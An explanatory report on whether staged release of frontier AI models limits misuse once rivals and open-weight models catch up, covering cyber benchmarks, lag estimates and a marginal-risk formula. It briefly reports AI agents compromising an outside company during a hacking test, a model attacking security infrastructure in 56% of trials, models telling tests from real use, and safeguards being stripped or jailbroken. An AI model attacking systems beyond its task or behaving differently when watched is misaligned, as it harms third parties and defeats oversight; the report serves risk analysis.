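# Whether staged deployment of AI limits risk when rivals and open-weight models offer the same capabilities

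## What is staged deployment, and how can diffusion undo it?

Staged deployment means widening access to an AI model in steps, each of which the developer can delay, narrow or reverse for as long as it controls access. A developer might let its own staff use a new model first, then a few outside testers, then approved companies, then the public. The steps are separated by gates, which are conditions the model has to meet before it reaches more users or gains more permissions. A gate can require a certain test result, or filters that hired attackers have failed to get past.

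*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places staged release second on a six-level scale of access from fully closed to fully open. One of its examples is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Each stage released a larger model that was free to download. Developers who speak of staging today usually mean instead that they gradually give more users access to one model through their own service.

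That change matters because a developer has much more control over a closed model than over an open-weight one. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor them, restrict them or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer has published its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. These models are often called "open source", but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them because their developers don't release the training code and data.

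### From internal use to published weights

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through most of the sequence. Internal use came first, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an evaluation that could block this use. It tested the model's alignment, roughly whether it stays within what its operators have authorised. For the next stage, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of outside testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more people doing defensive work.

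The rest of the product had a faster release schedule. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that it would go to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and to programmers who connect their own software to the model. The stages therefore differ in what users may do as well as in who has access, so two people using the same model may be able to do quite different things with it. OpenAI also varies permissions by account, and the model refuses a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI assesses as high-risk.

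The stage limited to vetted customers can be very small. OpenAI planned to start its June 2026 preview of the preceding series, GPT-5.6, with 20 partners the US government had approved, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. It released the models to the public in July.

General access then relies on safeguards, measures against harmful use such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Developers admit that these are imperfect. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the older series.

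Publishing the weights is the last step, and many developers never do it with their best models. The Chinese company Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the company first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then offered broader access through its own service, and released the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations.

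A developer can reverse every one of these steps except the last. Anthropic reversed a release in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. Within a month Anthropic had added safeguards and the government had lifted the restrictions, though Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) adds that Mythos remained open only to some "trusted" US organisations.

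Nobody can undo the release of model weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) observes that the developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and that people who want the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Even a closed model's release is only partly reversible. Withdrawing access stops further use, but it does not take back an attack tool that someone has already built with the model or answers that someone has already collected from it.

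### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Several of the most prominent restrictions of 2026 concern hacking. A vulnerability is a weakness in code that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the program or procedure that uses it, for instance to run the attacker's commands on somebody else's computer. An attacker can know of a vulnerability without having an exploit for it, since some are very hard to exploit. Breaking into a well-protected system often takes several vulnerabilities in a row. In one of OpenAI's assessments, Astra chained vulnerabilities into an attack that began when a browser opened a prepared file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed compartment meant to contain such code, and ran commands on the machine underneath.

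A patch is the maintainer's repair. It protects only the machines on which someone has installed it.

The danger then depends heavily on whether the maintainer knows about the flaw. If not, there is no patch, and security people call the flaw a zero-day because the maintainer has had zero days to fix it. Once someone discloses the flaw to the maintainer, the maintainer can release a patch, and attackers race to write an exploit before users install it. The patch can also help attackers, who can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Zero-days therefore endanger everyone who runs the software, while disclosed flaws mainly endanger those who update slowly.

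Test scores in this area are easy to misread without that distinction. ExploitBench, a standard test, measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the set, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. The perfect score shows that Astra can attack unpatched machines. The two zero-days are more worrying, and they come closer to OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way a model can meet that level is by developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human help.

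### Five routes of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to other developers and users, by whatever route. There are five main ones:

- Another developer builds a model that can do the same things. By late June 2026 OpenAI was calling GPT-5.6 Sol competitive on ExploitBench with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted in April.
- A developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.
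- A developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) the company accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- Somebody steals or leaks the weights. Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, and Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.
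- The price of a given capability falls until people who could not afford it can. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the cost, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6* reports.

Restricting access to a model hinders some of these routes much more than others. Distillation needs a huge number of queries, so a model with 20 vetted customers should be much harder to copy that way than one on public sale. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, the laboratory redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. (The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses.) Theft depends more on how well the developer guards its computers than on how many customers it has. Restricting access also does almost nothing to prevent or delay independent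 development by rivals with enough chips and talent.

### The objection

Suppose an attacker wants an exploit for a hospital's software. One developer has a model that would write it but restricts access to that model. A second developer offers a substitute, meaning another available model that serves the purpose about as well. The attacker uses the substitute, and the hospital suffers the same break-in on the same day, so the restriction changes only which company's model the attacker uses.

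Restricting access can still hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes what happened after a breach involving OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but the safeguards on US models got in the way, so it used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published makes the broader point that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. If that is right, restrictions that attackers can bypass do more harm than good, because they slow down only the people who comply.

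This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with a stated baseline, such as no AI at all or a rival's current model. Tse and colleagues accept a version of it, saying that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The case against gates applies the same logic, that withholding a model doesn't reduce risk if releasing it would add none.

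The inference is sound, but its premise holds only if the substitute is good enough for this attacker's particular job, within the attacker's reach, and free of safeguards that would stop the attack. A rival's closed model that refuses the request is not a substitute. An open-weight model that needs a rack of specialised chips to run is out of reach for a lone amateur, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest such models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But they explain that this offers little reassurance, because one professional team can strip out the safeguards and re-release the model for ordinary users to download and run.

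The substitute must also exist already. If a rival is only expected to have the same capability soon, there is still a delay, and much of the disagreement about staging is about how long that delay will last and whether anyone will do anything useful during it.

### Misuse and accident

The harms discussed so far are misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do damage. An accident is harm that a product causes without anyone intending it. OpenAI plans for both with Astra, listing malicious actors who use the model and, separately, unauthorised actions the model takes without a malicious user.

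The objection is much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because someone who wants to break into a hospital will look for a model that helps, while nobody goes looking for a model to cause an accident. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents (models working through a task on their own) compromised an outside company's systems while taking a hacking test. Equally capable models elsewhere did not make that break-in more likely, and better controls at OpenAI could have prevented it. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already had on its public products would have done so.

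Equally capable models can also differ in how often they cause accidents. OpenAI later built a test modelled on the incident, in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of trials, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. This evidence is limited because the developer designed the test, and Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. But it does suggest that a model's behaviour is partly specific to that product, and a rival's release does not change it.

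An exception is that customers who are denied access may adopt a rival's less tested model, and the accident risk then moves to that model. Users can also weaken an open-weight model's safeguards without noticing when they retrain it for harmless purposes.

### Four replies

Those who favour staging can accept that substitutes will arrive. Their most common reply is that a delay gives time for adaptation, meaning changes outside the model that reduce the harm a capability does, such as repairing software. Selected defenders get a head start, a period when they have the capability and attackers cannot yet obtain it. The AI company Thinking Machines defends staged releases on these grounds in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, even for models whose weights it plans to publish. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3,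 it also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. But the reply succeeds only if maintainers write patches and users install them before the head start ends.

Staged deployment also lets a developer learn from early use. With few users, the developer can see where its safeguards fail while a failure still does limited damage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues that the developer can also update or shut down every running copy with little disruption at this stage. Testing before release does not replace this, and OpenAI acknowledged at the GPT-5.6 preview that "no evaluation can represent every product configuration". This benefit is more reliable than the head start because it does not depend on what rivals have released. However, 20 approved partners are unlikely to attack a model the way the public will,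 which limits what the developer can learn.

An argument for staged deployment despite diffusion is that one developer's caution changes what others do. Solaiman argued in 2023 that release choices for weaker systems would set a precedent for stronger ones. The delay of GLM-5.3's weights may be an example of this influence. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner is not a fully independent observer, because Concordia works with Z.ai, the model's developer. Other companies had delayed releases earlier, but those delays may not have caused Z.ai's.

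Lastly, a developer that keeps control of its model can respond when it learns of a problem, as Anthropic did in June. This ability is useful against accidents whatever rivals do, but it is less useful against misuse once an open-weight substitute is available, because an attacker who loses access to the closed model can still use the open one. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model's public weights.

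## How soon do rivals and open-weight models match a restricted model?

How long a restriction can matter depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a specified group of other models. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Closed rivals often catch up faster, and on some tests they have no lag. The estimates differ mainly because researchers compared different things.

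### Measuring the open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day of the period, it found the highest-scoring open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

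The average lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because a model can pass it while probably still being worse. If the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the average lag grows to six months.

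Epoch's method also gives a shorter time than the one a developer needs when deciding whether to restrict a model, which is how long an open-weight model will take to match it. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. By these central estimates, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind, because a leading model first beat its score in November. But if OpenAI had restricted GPT-5 from the start, an open-weight model would have taken about eight months to match it.

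The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures hacking ability instead of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though only eight of the 70 tasks are expert-level.

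The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

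DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, performed worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on the same network. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must be longer than AISI's headline range. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not optimise its set-up for them.

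The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard they are, using a statistical method from educational testing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models overall.

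| Measured by | Open-weight model | Compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | About 4 months |
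| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Nearly 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag can depend on the choice of tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school mathematics contest problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but these problems are too easy to separate the two models. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

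Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train for questions they have never seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that could not have been in its training data. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its estimate of four months may be too short.

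Open-weight models also lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in technical depth on limited tasks. But it completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, completed three of 13. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so the lag may be twice as long on long attacks as on short tasks. The best closed models have since moved much further ahead, completing nine of ten and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity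 concerns in new tests*.

An index combines such tasks, and its result depends on the mix. Epoch AI also has a hacking-only index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. A model that writes good exploits but fails partway through long attacks will therefore look closer to the leaders on that index than in Irregular's scenarios.

The estimated lag also depends on which models are counted as followers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It had earlier found an average lag of only three months for open-weight models from all countries. Chinese developers now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but American companies such as Meta did in 2023 and early 2024, which would explain part of the difference.

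Careful testing before release also makes a developer's lead look smaller than it is, because a model can exist long before anyone outside the company hears of it. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes and releases an equal one in August. The rival is four months behind by release date but seven months behind by completion date.

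Both the completion date and the access date matter when judging a restriction. The time rivals need to catch up is counted from completion, but outside defenders can't use the model until they get access. Epoch's comparison may also leave out a restricted model, because it includes only models with enough public test results.

All these figures measure how long ago the leading models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. They don't predict when open-weight models will match today's leaders. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. Its figure of four to seven months describes how quickly open-weight models caught up with models from before those jumps.

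### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave an early indication of whether open-weight models would match the jump just as quickly. The company released it through its own service in July and planned to publish the weights later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading closed models.

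The clearest shortfall was on ExploitBench. For each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, a model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit at 16 stages, starting with reaching the faulty code. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any command on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. But Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. A model can evidently score 32% without achieving it once, so the percentages alone make Kimi K3 look more useful to an attacker than it was.

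On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes ran only a small selection of tests and call the results preliminary. They also switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do.

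Three months after the jump, the newest open-weight contender had not matched it, but GLM-5.3 came close one month later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced the model in August with a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark separately and got slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 (24.4% and 21.4%). Still, Anthropic's own tests also found GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview comparable on some exploit tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

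On this one skill, the lag behind Mythos Preview was about four months to the announcement of GLM-5.3 and somewhat longer to the release of its weights. That is close to the earlier averages, even though the jump was unusually large. But GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the leaders. In Z.ai's own comparison, Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%.

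### Closed rivals are faster

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, with 70.5% against Mythos Preview's 65.6%. Judging by that benchmark alone, Anthropic never had a lead to protect.

Mythos Preview did, however, start with a large lead in exploits. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* records arbitrary code execution by Mythos Preview on 18 flaws and by GPT-5.5 on only one. If OpenAI was right that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, that lead had ended by late June. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol even finished ahead of Mythos 5 on AISI's network attack.

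These cases suggest that the strongest closed developers trail each other by zero to three months, though two companies over a few months are thin evidence for a general rule. The short lag is unsurprising, since both companies have large stocks of chips and each was working on its next model well before the other announced anything. A rival's closed model arrives sooner than an open-weight one, but its safeguards usually make it a worse substitute for the restricted model from an attacker's point of view.

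### How followers catch up

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text to produce a base model, then post-train it to do particular kinds of work. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a gain Z.ai achieved within about two months.

Z.ai used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Each task needs an environment, which is a simulated workspace with a way to check the result. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build many of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai accepted that agent's grades only if the agent had passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

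This explains how the gap in exploits could close so abruptly between July and August. Pretraining a new base model takes a lot of computing power, but a developer that already has a good one can quickly improve a specific skill if it can generate enough tasks with checkable answers. Writing exploits suits this kind of training well because an exploit either takes over its target or doesn't. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than the company had intended. A developer may therefore match a restricted capability without trying to.

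Followers can also train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not answer a request for comment. In Interconnects' view, distillation plays a minor part, because copying a model's answers doesn't supply training environments or the systems to use them at scale. It says American data companies may be selling Chinese laboratories many of the same environments they sell to American ones, though it is unsure how large that trade is.

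The disagreement matters because restricting access hinders distillation far more than independent development. GLM-5.3 suggests that independent development contributes more than distillation, at least for exploits, because Z.ai made the model much better at them by extending its own training. But Z.ai is the main source for how it trained the model, and it has an obvious interest in denying that it copied anyone.

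Falling training costs help both followers and leaders, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance, a smaller company can afford to train a model that only the leaders could train before. The leaders can use the same method with their much larger stock of chips to train a better model than they could before. Capabilities spread, but the companies that spend most on computing can still reach new ones first.

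The danger can grow even if the lag stays constant. If open-weight models always stay four months behind, the ones released each year are still more capable than the last. Once an open-weight model can produce the exploit an attacker needs, it makes no difference to the attacker that the leading developers have better models.

### The cost of running the models

In AISI's tests, open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

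Part of that difference comes from comparing new open-weight models with older closed ones. Against closed models of about the same age, the cost advantage can be small. On a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task. Among closed models, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34, but Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84, the same cost per task as the open-weight Kimi K3.

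Cost probably affects the number of attacks more than whether any particular attack happens. Few criminals would abandon a promising break-in to save $85, but the difference between $85 and $1.19 per network would matter to someone who wants to try thousands of them.

### Why a benchmark lag is not a lag in harm

A model may score well on AISI's simulated network before it can cause harm on a real one. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers built in a route to the goal, and the attacker starts inside the network. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can keep trying in the simulation, but on a real network its first failure may alert the owner.

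Some scores also reflect memorized code. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so it isn't clear how much this distorts the measured lag.

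Attackers may still use a new capability to cause harm before defenders can respond. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Even a restriction that lasts longer than the benchmark lag may then end before the hospital is ready.

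Harm can also begin before an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, because some targets take less skill to attack. An attack on an up-to-date browser may need full exploits, which Kimi K3 never produced. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

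## How much misuse does a restriction prevent once a substitute exists?

A restriction usually prevents less misuse once a substitute exists, but it still prevents some unless every blocked attacker switches to the substitute and does as much damage with it. There is little direct evidence on how many attackers switch, so estimates rely on assumptions about attackers' behaviour and comparisons of models' test scores.

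### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating how much misuse an open-weight model adds:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, because a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
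3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds harm beyond the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could strengthen the defences in response, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

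Skipping the existing risk can make a model look more dangerous than it is. An open-weight model may give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but much of that information is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. (The models in those studies were far weaker than today's.)

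When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open-weight model.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce them, but open-weight image models let people without much skill do so, and users can retrain the models to depict a particular person. Several real cases had already caused clear harm. Restricting the models would no longer help much, since many of them run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They therefore preferred action against the tailored versions and against the spread of the images.

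The low estimate for hacking depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are much less safe now that anyone can download GLM-5.3.

Most research does not go through all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They conclude that those six could not show on their own that open-weight models had made society less safe, though they don't conclude that the studies were wrong. By the same reasoning, an incomplete study cannot show that a model is harmless.

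Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and rival models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't even list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### The choice of baseline

A model's marginal risk can be large or zero, depending on what it is compared with. GLM-5.3 gives an attacker a lot more help with exploits than having no AI at all, and noticeably more than earlier open-weight models such as Kimi K3. It gives little or no more help than Mythos Preview, but few attackers could get access to Mythos Preview.

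*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* effectively uses a post-AI baseline, because it defines marginal risk as risk beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose.

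A developer deciding today whether to keep a restriction needs to compare the risk of lifting it with what attackers can already do using existing tools, including any AI models they can actually use for the purpose. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed release isn't automatically safe, so anyone comparing it with open release has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work.

It is less clear whether a developer should count models that rivals have not released yet as substitutes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if developers do this, every company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

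The same paper recommends stating increases in risk as absolute amounts, not percentages. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The benefit of a restriction is also easier to judge as the number of attacks it prevents than as a percentage.

### An invented example

Suppose attackers would use a new model for 100 equally harmful break-ins a month if its developer released it without a gate. Call this monthly harm H. The gate blocks a share b of H, here 80%. The other 20 break-ins a month still happen because some attackers get past the gate with stolen accounts or jailbreaks.

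The calculation covers T months, here 24. An open-weight substitute appears after L months, here five, which is within the range of recent lags. From then on, a share s of the harm that the restriction had been blocking occurs anyway, because attackers switch to the substitute.

If s is 90%, the gate averts 80 break-ins a month for the first five months, or 400. For the remaining 19 months it averts only the 10% of blocked harm that does not return, which is eight break-ins a month, or 152. The total is 552 out of the 2,400 break-ins that would have happened without a gate, or 23%. In general:

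Harm averted = bH[L + (1 − s)(T − L)]

If only half of the blocked harm returns, the gate prevents 1,160 break-ins, or 48%. The table shows how many break-ins the gate prevents over the two years for different values of s and L. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of blocked harm that returns | Substitute after 1 month | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 400 | 800 |
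| 90% | 264 | 552 | 912 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,160 | 1,360 |
| 0% | 1,920 | 1,920 | 1,920 |

The share of harm that returns once a substitute appears can matter more than the length of the lag before it appears. With a five-month lag and 90% of the harm returning, a sixth month of lag would prevent another 72 break-ins. Reducing the share that returns to 80% would prevent another 152, about as much as two extra months of lag. If less than about 74% of the harm returns, the restriction prevents more harm after the substitute appears than before.

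This is why a rival's closed model may undermine a restriction less than an open-weight model would, even if the closed model appears much sooner. If a closed substitute arrives after one month but its safeguards still prevent half of the harm the restriction had blocked, the restriction averts 1,000 break-ins. If an open-weight substitute arrives after five months and brings back 90% of that harm, the restriction averts 552. The first figure would fall once an open-weight model also became available.

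With full switching, the gate averts 400 break-ins whether T is one year or ten. That is 33% of the total over one year but only 3% over ten, so a critic can make the gate look useless by choosing a longer T.

The formula also leaves out several things that could change the result a lot:

- Some attackers may wait. If they carry out half of the blocked break-ins later with the substitute, the gate averts 200 in the case of full switching, not 400.
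- The substitute may be worse. If 90% of attackers switch but succeed only 60% as often, just 54% of the blocked harm returns, and the gate averts about 1,100 break-ins instead of 552.
- Attackers differ in how much damage they do. If half of them switch but that half would have caused nine tenths of the harm, the right value of s is 90%, not 50%.
- Monthly harm can change. It may rise as attackers learn to use the model, or fall if defenders repair their software during the delay.
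- The gate may also block defenders, and any attacks they would have prevented count against it.

Differences between attackers are probably the biggest limit on what restrictions can prevent. Skilled, well-funded attackers are the most likely to find and run a substitute, and they can also do the most damage. A restriction may therefore stop many amateurs without preventing much of the harm.

### Would blocked attackers switch?

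Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a developer's safeguards would prevent nothing if attackers knew about a rival's risky model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, assumes the two models are equally capable. It concerns companies that lower their safeguards because a rival's are weaker, but the same conditions determine whether all the harm blocked by a restriction returns once a substitute exists.

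Williams and colleagues question whether attackers will know about the substitute. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and attackers may choose a famous model over a more capable one they have never heard of. Lowering the famous model's safeguards would then help them even though a better substitute was already available.

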